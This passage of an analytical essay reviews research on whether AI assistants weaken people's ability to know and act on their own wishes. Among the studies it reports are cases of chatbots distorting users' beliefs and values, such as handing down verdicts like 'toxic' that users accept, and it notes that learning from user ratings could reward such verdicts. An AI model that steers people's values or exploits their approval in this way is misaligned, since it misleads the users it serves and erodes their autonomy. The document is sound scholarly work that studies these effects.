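Both figures leave out everyone who never opened the chatbot. If we include them, participants in the first experiment followed wrong advice on about 42% of the puzzles where it was available. Many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway, since participants without a chatbot failed more than half of the puzzles. Some of those who "followed" the chatbot had probably made the same mistake themselves and were glad to see it confirmed. Others may have checked its explanation and found it convincing, which hardly counts as surrender. The 14-point drop in accuracy better measures the harm the wrong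 answers did.

These puzzles have correct answers, so a participant who copies "10 cents" is in the same position as Fred asking for box A. An AI that extrapolates the participant's volition can treat the copied answer as information and replace it with the correct one. The results are more worrying for questions with no known correct answer. Participants in the third experiment learned immediately from feedback when they were wrong, but nobody can give such feedback to a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job. If she accepts its answer and feels surer for having asked, nothing may happen afterwards to make her doubt it.

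### Three senses of dilution

Suppose that for a year Helen has let an assistant plan her free evenings. It mostly books concerts, and she mostly goes. Someone who suspects that this has diluted her volition could mean any of three things:

- *Lost ability.* The assistant stops working one Friday, and Helen finds that she can't work out what she would like to do.
- *Thinner evidence.* Helen would rather stay at home and paint, and she knows it, but she rarely bothers to change the plan. Anyone who judged by her calendar would think she loved concerts.
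- *Changed wants.* Helen used to prefer painting, and she now prefers concerts because the assistant kept booking them.

Any of these can happen without the others, and each causes a different problem for an AI that tries to serve Helen. If she can no longer work something out, the AI could do some of that thinking for her, since extrapolation already includes better thinking, as long as she still has preferences for it to start from. If the evidence is thin, the AI needs to find better evidence. If her wants have changed, even perfect evidence of what she wants now won't settle whether the AI should go by the old preference or the new one.

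### Lost ability

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of lost ability, and also one of the weakest. In it, 54 people wrote essays over three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest coupling between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them a few minutes later. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and the unaided writers used it. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker coupling. Kosmyna and colleagues call the suspected harm "cognitive debt" and describe their findings as preliminary.

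Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They add that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for running so many. The study's report also contradicts itself about who quoted better in the fourth session. The search-engine group also had outside help but quoted their essays as well as the unaided writers did, which doesn't fit the idea that more help means more cognitive debt.

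Stanković and colleagues also point out that weaker coupling could reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy. The low sense of ownership may have been accurate, because the ChatGPT group had written less. People whose essays are partly written for them have less to do and less to remember, so they could show all these effects without having lost any ability.

Randomised trials test ability more directly by letting some people practise with an AI and then testing everyone without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues. High-school students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better during mathematics practice than those without it, but worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints and held back full solutions avoided most of the loss. The students who did worse had not noticed that they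 were learning less.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first trial, participants practised 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, although there was no penalty for guessing.

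The study's design explains part of that gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this minimum by copying answers. In the second trial, they screened people on problems that everyone did alone before the practice began. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

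Most of the AI users in the second trial (61%) said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Asking for answers may not explain the gap, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who had access to it but never used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help from an AI. The groups probably already differed in ways that three easy screening problems didn't detect. The logic-puzzle study in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, against 3.86 for the rest, but they had chosen whether to ask.

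An experiment by Maier and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of people's habits. Its 704 participants also practised fractions, and most had an assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Between exercises, some saw a summary of how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The summary roughly halved their odds of asking for a full solution and raised their odds of solving a problem in the unaided test by about half. Offering more points for using less help had no detectable effect. This suggests that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the feedback may have had more effect than the money, although it was about people's answers rather than their habits.

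The evidence is less clear on how long the losses last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library, and a study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill. The paper concludes that such results alone don't establish lasting skill loss. However, Liu and colleagues cite one study by Barcaui in which undergraduates' performance stayed lower for some time after AI-assisted coursework.

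Most of these participants were also still learning the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people still developing an ability from people who already have it, and notes that controlled studies mostly cover the first group. A student who copies solutions fails to gain an ability rather than losing one. If working out what one wants is at all like a skill, people who haven't yet learned to do it may be most at risk. A teenager who asks a chatbot which subject to study might never get the practice, whereas Helen had spent years planning her own evenings.

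Nobody in these trials had to work out what they wanted. The most relevant finding is that people gave up sooner, since deciding whether to leave a job, for example, takes long and sometimes unpleasant thought. But Liu and colleagues measured persistence on fraction problems, over a few minutes and with nothing at stake, and the effect was clearest in the trial with the flawed screening.

### Thinner evidence of what a person wants

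People commonly infer what someone prefers from what she chooses. This works because she would probably have chosen differently if her preferences had been different. That becomes less true as she delegates more to a chatbot.

Suppose an observer thinks Helen is equally likely to prefer concerts or painting, and knows that she does what she prefers nine times out of ten when she plans an evening herself. If she plans an evening herself and goes to a concert, the observer should be 90% sure that she prefers concerts.

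Now suppose she accepts the assistant's plan on four evenings out of five, and it proposes a concert 70% of the time whatever she prefers. The chance of finding her at a concert is then:

- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74 if she prefers concerts
- 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58 if she prefers painting

Seeing her at a concert raises the probability that she prefers them from 50% to only 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.58), or about 56%.

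An observer who knew these rates could still learn Helen's preference by watching for long enough. But even if she prefers painting, she spends 58% of her evenings at concerts, so an observer who assumed that she chose every evening herself would wrongly conclude that she prefers concerts, and would become more confident with more evenings. After ten evenings, six of them at concerts, that observer would be about 99% sure.

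Her evenings would be better evidence of what she wants if the assistant planned them around her tastes. But it would have to learn those tastes from evidence such as what she told it or what she did before it took over. An AI extrapolating her volition would do better to use that evidence directly, since her acceptance of the assistant's plans adds little to it.

Helen's requests can also reveal more than the answers she accepts. Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, analysed 564 prompts from university students who had to write an essay combining two texts. They separated prompts in which the student directed the work, such as a request to move the last paragraph to the beginning, from prompts that left everything to the AI, such as a request for a 300-word synthesis. Only the first kind shows something of how the student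 wants the essay to go. Students who sent more prompts tended to write less of the final text themselves, so a long record of someone's conversations with an AI doesn't necessarily reveal much of that person's thinking.

Asking people is the obvious remedy, but the form of the question matters. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who felt that they had given up their judgement over what an AI was doing. This emerged only in their open answers and group discussions, not in the survey's fixed-choice questions. An AI also cannot rely on how sure people say they are, because a chatbot raised confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments whether its answers were right or wrong.

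None of these studies directly measured how much evidence people lose by delegating. A researcher could measure this by having one group make their own choices and another delegate theirs, then testing how well an observer who sees only the choices can predict what each person wants after careful thought.

### Changed wants

The three conditions that Guingrich and colleagues set for belief offloading also fit a belief about what matters in one's life. The woman's assistant told her that living near her family mattered more to her than money. Her case would meet the conditions if she came to believe this at least partly because of how the assistant framed it, declined the job for that reason, and two years later turned down another without consulting the assistant. It would not qualify if the assistant had only reminded her of something she already believed.

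Guingrich and colleagues treat these conditions as matters of degree. They also expect that a settled belief can change related ones. The woman might come to think less of colleagues who moved away for work, or to see herself as unambitious. She may meet all three conditions and still be sure that she reached the belief on her own.

The conditions identify where a belief came from and whether it lasted, but they don't show that anything went wrong. If a chatbot convinced someone of the value of patience the way a good teacher would, that person could meet all three. Guingrich and colleagues say that an AI differs from ordinary testimony because it frames and combines material in a way the person would not have arrived at alone, but good teachers do that too. So an AI that extrapolates the woman's volition would still need something like Christman's test of whether she would keep the belief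 if she saw how she got it.

Guingrich and colleagues offer no data. The largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or actions that don't fit those values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't see it that way, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

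Automated classifiers rated each danger in the conversations as absent, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case for value judgements was a user who systematically left moral judgement to the AI, for instance by telling it they trusted only its ethical guidance. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

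About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people's values matter most, had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users nearly always asked for the AI's judgements, for example on whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI often replied with a verdict such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected.

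All of these figures are for potential harm, because a transcript usually doesn't show what a person's own values are. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI, and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%.

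The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the change and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted would probably see nothing wrong.

The severity ratings are also rough. Over 95% of the main classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The sample covers only one company's product during one week. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be due to changes in the models, in who left ratings, or in what those users were willing to disclose.

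Those ratings are another example of weak evidence. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They did so even when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but much less often when there were signs of distorted action, which often came with regret. Their approval seems to depend on whether they had noticed a problem rather than whether there was one. An AI that used ratings to learn people's wishes might learn to give more verdicts.

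No study has yet shown whether regular use of an assistant changes people's values in a lasting way. Shaw and Nave's participants solved only seven puzzles, and Liu and colleagues' participants took part for only about 15 minutes. Sharma and colleagues could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Kosmyna and colleagues followed people for four months but didn't ask about their values.

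To find out, researchers would have to record people's values, then randomly assign some to use an assistant for a year or more and others to go without. After a few weeks in which nobody used one, they would ask both groups about their values again. They would also need to show the users how the assistant had influenced them and see which changes they kept. Finding people for such a study may already be hard, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote.

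### The case for delegation

Handing over a decision can also help people get what they want. Fred would have got his diamond if he had let a well-informed helper choose the box. A good assistant can bring a person's decisions closer to her volition when she lacks knowledge, time or patience.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since it may be best to defer to a system that is statistically more accurate than oneself. They designed their chatbot to be wrong about half the time, but a current assistant would rarely fail at such puzzles. For questions of that kind, the accuracy people gained when the chatbot was right is a better guide to everyday use than the accuracy they lost when it was wrong.

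Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, she has lost no power over her life unless she needed that skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on it. They say that deference isn't always a loss of control either, since it can be appropriate for children with their parents and some adults freely choose it.

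Delegation also frees time and attention. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that offloading can improve people's memory for new material. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. Of the answers, 45% mentioned faster work on familiar tasks, 36.9% mentioned work that had been beyond the developers' reach, and 12.4% mentioned new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. The question covered only gains, so the survey provides little evidence about what the developers might have lost. Still, a person who can finish a project that used to be impossible for her has more ways to act on what she wants.

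Suppose Helen hands her insurance, tax return and weekly shopping to an AI assistant so that she can paint. She has decided what deserves her attention, and what she hands over and what she keeps show a good deal about what she cares about. She can no longer compare insurance policies, but that has nothing to do with her volition. An AI that insisted that she choose a policy herself, for the sake of her autonomy, would be ignoring what she wants.

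This defence is strongest when Helen sets the aim and would find out if the assistant missed it. She will notice if the shopping is wrong, but she may not notice a bad insurance policy until she makes a claim. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that she wouldn't catch the mistake by reading the assistant's explanation. She can keep more control without redoing all the work, as some of the software students did when they edited the AI's plan before it wrote any code and had it work in small steps that they could test.

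The defence is weakest when she also lets the assistant choose her aim. If she tells it to find the cheapest insurance policy that covers her studio, an AI extrapolating her volition can treat the instruction as part of her and the assistant's choice of policy as information, which it can replace if there is a better one. If she asks the assistant what she should do with her life and does whatever it says, her instruction contains almost nothing about what she wants. The assistant's plan is then an outside influence until she has thought about it and made it her own.

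## AI that speaks for people who cannot

Helen could cancel a concert whenever she liked, but some people have less choice about relying on an AI because illness has taken away their speech or their capacity to make decisions. The AI's output may then be almost all that others can treat as the person's will. In one real case, a man who cannot speak chooses what to say from replies drafted by a chatbot. A proposal from medical ethics would use a language model to predict for doctors what an unconscious patient would have chosen.

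### A conversation from drafted replies

Bradford Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He is the third person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink, one of Elon Musk's companies. The trade publication CIOTechOutlook describes the equipment that takes him from an intention to a spoken sentence:

1. The implant's 1,024 electrodes pick up activity in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and the implant sends the signals to a computer by Bluetooth.
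2. The computer turns the signals into movements of a cursor, which Smith can use to type.
3. In conversation he can instead use a Neuralink chat application powered by Musk's chatbot Grok 3. It listens and drafts replies, and he selects one with the cursor.
4. The computer speaks the reply in a copy of his own voice, which an AI made from recordings that predate his illness.

Typing a ten-word answer with a cursor can take dozens of selections, whereas choosing a drafted reply takes one. The time saved matters in conversation, because people change the subject while someone is still typing.

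Smith told his followers on X, "I am typing this with my brain." Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reported that he was also using Grok to draft his answers to them. It repeated MIT Technology Review's concern that this blurs the line between what Smith means to say and what Grok suggests. According to the Futurism article, the chatbot could make it much easier for him to express himself, but could also make the result less his own.

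Smith's statement is compatible with the worry. His brain moves the cursor whether he is spelling out a word or picking a draft, so the implant shows who made the choice but not who thought of the words. The part of the system inside his skull only moves the cursor, and the drafted sentences come from outside.

Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, has an implant that instead produces sentences from his own brain activity. It was 99% accurate in controlled tests and, by his own assessment, 92% accurate in daily use, according to The Register's *AI and brain-computer interface allow speechless ALS patient to work full-time*. When the system makes a mistake, Harrell can see that the output differs from the sentence he had in mind. Smith may have had no sentence in mind when the drafts appeared, so he has less to compare them with.

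Suppose a neighbour invites Smith to a barbecue, but Smith is tired and would rather stay at home. The app offers four replies, and the only refusal is "Sorry, we have plans that day." He could type the truth instead, but the neighbour is waiting, so he picks the refusal. He has declined, as he wanted to, but the excuse came from the app. An AI that later extrapolated his volition should count the refusal as his. It shouldn't conclude that he had plans, or that he prefers excuses to honesty.

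Smith can pick one of four drafts or reject them all, so his selection can distinguish only five possibilities, however eloquent the drafts are. When he types a sentence himself, he could have written almost anything, so that sentence is much better evidence of what he wanted to say.

He is still responsible for the replies he picks. People buy greeting cards with verses they would never have written, sign them and mean them. He hears the question, sees the drafts and can take back the excuse the next day. If he would stand by a reply after having time to write his own, it passes much the same test of endorsement as the opinions in Nora's essay. The drafts are in effect predictions of what he might want to say, and unlike a patient in a coma, he can correct them.

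### Surrogates and the preference predictor

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman. Her heart stopped, and lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the treatment to continue.

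When a patient lacks the capacity to decide, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a relative. In many places the surrogate must choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she had the capacity, and the moral claim that other people ought to act on the answer.

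Surrogates misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Earp and colleagues say that surrogates predict patients' wishes only slightly better than chance (50% for a yes-or-no choice) when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, which is when doctors most need to know what the patient wanted.

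*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A prediction that matched a patient's wishes last year could therefore be wrong today.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, and an algorithm would predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age and gender. Critics objected that this relies on what similar people want rather than on the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with a *personalised* patient preference predictor, or P4.

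The P4 would be a language model that engineers *fine-tune*, or train further, on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and past treatment decisions. Better still, while she was well, the patient could answer questions about hypothetical treatments or make a series of choices between, say, a longer life and less pain. After she lost capacity, her relatives could add what they knew. Engineers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more times than on her shopping history.

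Doctors and relatives would then describe the situation and ask what she would choose. The P4 is also meant to estimate how sure she would be and how she would want others to decide for her, such as how much say her family should have. In S's case, it might predict that she would very likely want tube feeding to continue, even if most women her age would not.

### What the tests measured

Nobody had built and formally tested a full P4 by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Several studies have tested parts of the idea.

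The largest study with real people is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. Their models, which were not language models, were right up to 70.6% of the time, and even the one that used only demographic data did better than the participants' own partners.

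Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on artificial patients whose choices came from statistical models of real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 saw 28 choices by each of 50 artificial cancer patients and predicted 20 more with 70.5% accuracy. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, GPT-4 predicted which of two donor kidneys each of 605 artificial patients would accept. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. The four extra choices added only 4.5 percentage points, so much of the accuracy probably came from knowing what most patients would prefer. Artificial patients' choices are also more regular than real patients' because they follow a formula.

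*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found less evidence that language models learn about individuals from examples. Including 20 of a person's moral choices in the prompt improved the models' predictions of that person's other choices little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose one option. So the examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models didn't use it reliably. This gives some support to the plan to fine-tune a P4 rather than just show a general model examples.

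Earp and colleagues place more hope in a study by Park and colleagues, who based AI simulations of 1,052 people on two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched about 68% of answers, not 85%. Earp and colleagues describe the measure correctly, but they also compare "85% accuracy" with the accuracy of human surrogates, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

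Sim and colleagues came closest to testing a P4 with real people. In workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 40 and over trained an agent based on GPT-4o to speak for them. They told it which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they recorded whether they would want CPR, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed.

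Participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), but in nine of those they had chosen the opposite before seeing it. The recommendations matched people's original choices in only 56 cases (75%). Predicting the more common answer for everyone in each scenario, which would require hindsight, would have matched 53. With so few participants, the results are weak evidence that the agent had learned what was distinctive about each person.

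One participant said, "the bot give me words that describe what I'm feeling". Her choices had matched the agent's in all five scenarios, so the agent seems to have found words for views she already held, as the colleague did by supplying "abstruse". The nine changes of mind are harder to interpret. Some people may have noticed that their first answer didn't fit their own priorities, while others may have given way to a fluent explanation. Sim and colleagues say only that the influence went in both directions.

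Developers can't judge such systems by agreement alone, because agreement rises both when the model learns what people want and when it persuades them. The National University of Singapore is now developing a P4 as a "patient co-pilot" that predicts people's choices and helps them deliberate. Its project page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, cites the 86.7% agreement as an early result. The 75% figure is more relevant to predictions made when the patient can't answer.

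### Objections and replies

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma. If a patient left good evidence of her wishes, people can use it without a P4, and if she didn't, a P4 has too little to learn from. This is a real difficulty, but some patients fall between the two cases. Earp and colleagues point out that a model could go through far more material than any relative could remember, and years of emails may contain evidence of wishes the patient never stated outright.

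Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss models, raise two further problems. The first is that a fine-tuned model might fall back on views that were common in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical matter that depends on the fine-tuning method, and want to build a prototype to find out. That is reasonable, but the tests should include many people with unusual wishes, because a model that gives everyone the majority's answer can score well on average and still fail the patients a personalised predictor was meant to help.

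The other problem is that, in Starke and Jox's view, respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying her personal reasoning, which requires knowing her and her story. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives don't always meet this standard either. If a grandfather said that he wouldn't want treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, his family can respect his wish without knowing the reason for it. Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could show evidence, such as an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

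The email is a good reason, but then the man's own words justify the decision, and the P4 has worked mainly as a search tool. His family can read the email and judge whether he meant it, which they can't do with a bare 80% probability that he would refuse treatment. A language model can also produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

Other critics worry that relatives may find it hard to argue with a machine that appears to have the answer. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sound confident even when they are wrong. They propose that a P4 should report its uncertainty, that its use should be optional, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They also cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning how often surrogates don't know their wishes.

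Heidi Mertes argues that it would be simpler to help people write *advance directives*, which are instructions for a time when they can't decide. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort to do this have had limited success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences medical decisions at the end of life. They accept that a P4 would face some of the same obstacles, since its best data would come from questionnaires that people would also have to fill in.

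Ben Schwan asks what a P4 should predict, which is the most important question for volition. Suppose a patient has always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. A P4 that predicts the choice she would actually make will predict that she would refuse a drip. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that it should instead identify the treatment that fits her deeper values, and that treatment might well include the drip. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he left Fred's hatred out of Fred's volition.

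This answer makes the P4 more attractive but much harder to test. Researchers check such predictors against what people say they would choose. A model that predicted this patient's refusal would pass that test and one that recommended the drip would fail, although on Earp and colleagues' own view the refusal is the wrong answer. Somebody also has to decide which of her wishes are deep and which are only fears, and a refusal that a doctor takes for a phobia may be a settled conviction.

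Testing the predictions is difficult even without this complication. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing them with people's answers just before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a project using patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Ahmad, the project's researcher, can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right. Patients who recover may differ from those who don't, and recovery can change what people want.

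### Predicting a will and being part of it

Even if a P4 had correctly predicted every decision S ever made, it wouldn't be part of her will, just as a husband who always knows what his wife will order isn't part of her choice. If the P4 now predicts that S would refuse tube feeding, and she would in fact have wanted it, the prediction is wrong and no one has any further reason to follow it.

Otto's notebook was different because his resolve to leave the paintings to the school was itself one of the things he wanted. The predictions of a model he had never consulted would not have the same standing, however accurate they were.

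Smith's drafts are predictions until he selects one, which makes it something he has said. S can no longer adopt a prediction as her own in this way, and her husband can't do it for her, though he may have to make the decision. But she could have done it in advance. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a P4 could fill in an advance directive while a person still has capacity, so that she can correct and approve it. If she gave it careful thought, the approved directive would be hers in much the same way as a plan that Otto had read and corrected would be his.

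The nine changes of mind in Singapore are another reason to write down one's own answer first, as Naaman does. Participants in a related workshop seem to have felt similarly. They initially preferred an agent with clear limits, based on what they had written themselves, to one that could act autonomously or evolve after they lost capacity (Choo, 2026).

An AI that extrapolated S's volition could therefore treat her emails and past choices as evidence of what she wanted, and treat any directive she had thought about and approved as part of her. A P4's output would be information, and the AI should replace it if somebody found a letter in which she had answered the question herself. The AI should leave out a prediction that only repeated what people in general want, because that would be an outside influence.

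The extrapolating AI would be a predictor of this kind. It would work out what people would want in circumstances they are not in, and accuracy alone would not make its conclusions part of their will. Its task would also be harder than a P4's. A P4 predicts what S, as she was before her illness, would choose. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would have to predict what people would want after learning and growing in ways that haven't happened yet, so there would often be no past choice to check the prediction against.

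Even a correct prediction of what a patient would want would answer only the factual half of substituted judgment, leaving open whether anyone should act on it. The case for acting is strongest for patients like S, who can't speak for themselves and for whom somebody has to decide. Most of the people such an AI would serve can still speak, so it could show them what it predicts they would want, explain why, and let them reject it, as Smith can reject a draft.

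## One assistant shared by many people: how an AI counts its own influence as theirs

A predictor like the P4 learns from one patient and predicts only that patient's preferences. Commercial assistants serve millions of people, and developers train new versions partly on what users write and which answers they prefer. Some of what users write and prefer already comes from earlier versions. An AI that treats all of it as independent evidence of what people believe or want is counting its own influence as theirs on a large scale.

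*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model of how this could go wrong. *Lock-in* here means that a belief becomes entrenched and nothing can reverse it. In the model, this happens because everyone mistakes old evidence for new, even though nobody is trying to persuade anyone and the AI gains nothing by changing people.

### How a measurement comes back

Suppose 100 people live around a lake and want to know how deep it is. Each of them takes a sounding every day, with some random error. They never talk to each other, but they all talk to the same AI, which learns from their beliefs and tells everyone its conclusion. (In the equations the AI takes a daily sounding too.)

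Each person has a private belief, based only on their own soundings, and an *aggregate belief*, which combines the private belief with what the AI reports. The AI sees only the aggregate belief. People weight each source by its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance, and add the precisions to get the precision of the combined belief. This method is correct if the sources are independent.

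People and the AI also discount each other's reports. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. A trust of 1 means taking a report as seriously as one's own evidence, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its stated precision. If both trusts are 0.1, a single sounding by one resident, Joan, travels like this:

1. Joan counts the sounding at its full weight of 1.
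2. The AI reads her belief and counts the sounding at 0.1.
3. The AI reports its conclusion to everyone. Each of the 100 people now counts Joan's sounding at an extra 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Joan does too, so she counts it at 1.01, although she has measured nothing new.
4. The AI reads all 100 beliefs again. The extra weight it finds there comes to 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1, exactly as much as it took from Joan in the first place.

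The AI still counts Joan's original report, so it now counts her sounding twice and will count it three times after another trip. Joan assumes that her view hasn't influenced the AI's, and the AI makes the same assumption about its influence on people.

### The threshold

Each round trip multiplies the returning weight by the number of people times both trusts. If N is the number of agents including the AI, this factor is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues derive the same quantity from a *trust matrix*, W, which records how far the agent in each row trusts the agent in each column:

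| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | … | Person N − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … | λ₁ |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Person N − 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |

If *p* lists the precisions of everyone's private beliefs and *q* those of their aggregate beliefs, then each day the new *q* equals the new *p* plus W times the old *q*. Evidence that has passed between agents *k* times has therefore gone through W *k* times. Whether it grows or fades depends on the *spectral radius* of W, the size of its largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a number η such that, for some list of values, multiplying by W has the same effect as multiplying every value by η. To find it, give the AI the value *a* and each person the value *b*:

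- The AI's row gives (N − 1)λ₁*b* = η*a*.
- Each person's row gives λ₂*a* = η*b*.

Together these give η² = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. All the other eigenvalues are zero, so the spectral radius is √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂). The square root appears because a round trip takes two steps, one to the AI and one back.

The threshold is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. In the lake example N is 101, for 100 people and one AI, so trusts of 0.1 put the group exactly on it. Slightly more or less trust changes the outcome:

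| Both trusts | Round-trip factor | How often the AI counts one sounding | What people come to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | Levels off at about 5.3 times | The true depth, with too much confidence |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Once more with every trip | The true depth, with far too much confidence |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | Grows without limit, by more on each trip | A false depth, with confidence that keeps growing exponentially |

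Above the threshold, old soundings have an advantage that new ones can never make up, because they have been round the loop more often. With trusts of 0.11, a sounding from day 101 has only about one fourteen-thousandth of the weight of one from day 1. The group in effect stops learning. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of its belief ever settling on the true value is then zero. (The theorem as printed refers to private beliefs, but those approach the true depth anyway, and the proof is about aggregate beliefs.)

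But "false" can mean only slightly wrong. If the errors in the soundings are independent, the equations imply that with trusts of 0.11 the group's final error is typically 2 or 3% of the error in a single sounding. The error is much larger if the early soundings share a mistake. Suppose a stretched rope makes everyone's readings a metre too deep for the first week, until somebody replaces it. Below the threshold, the correct readings gradually outweigh the bad ones. With trusts of 0.11, the first week keeps about half of the weight forever, so people's estimates stay about half a metre too deep while their confidence keeps growing.

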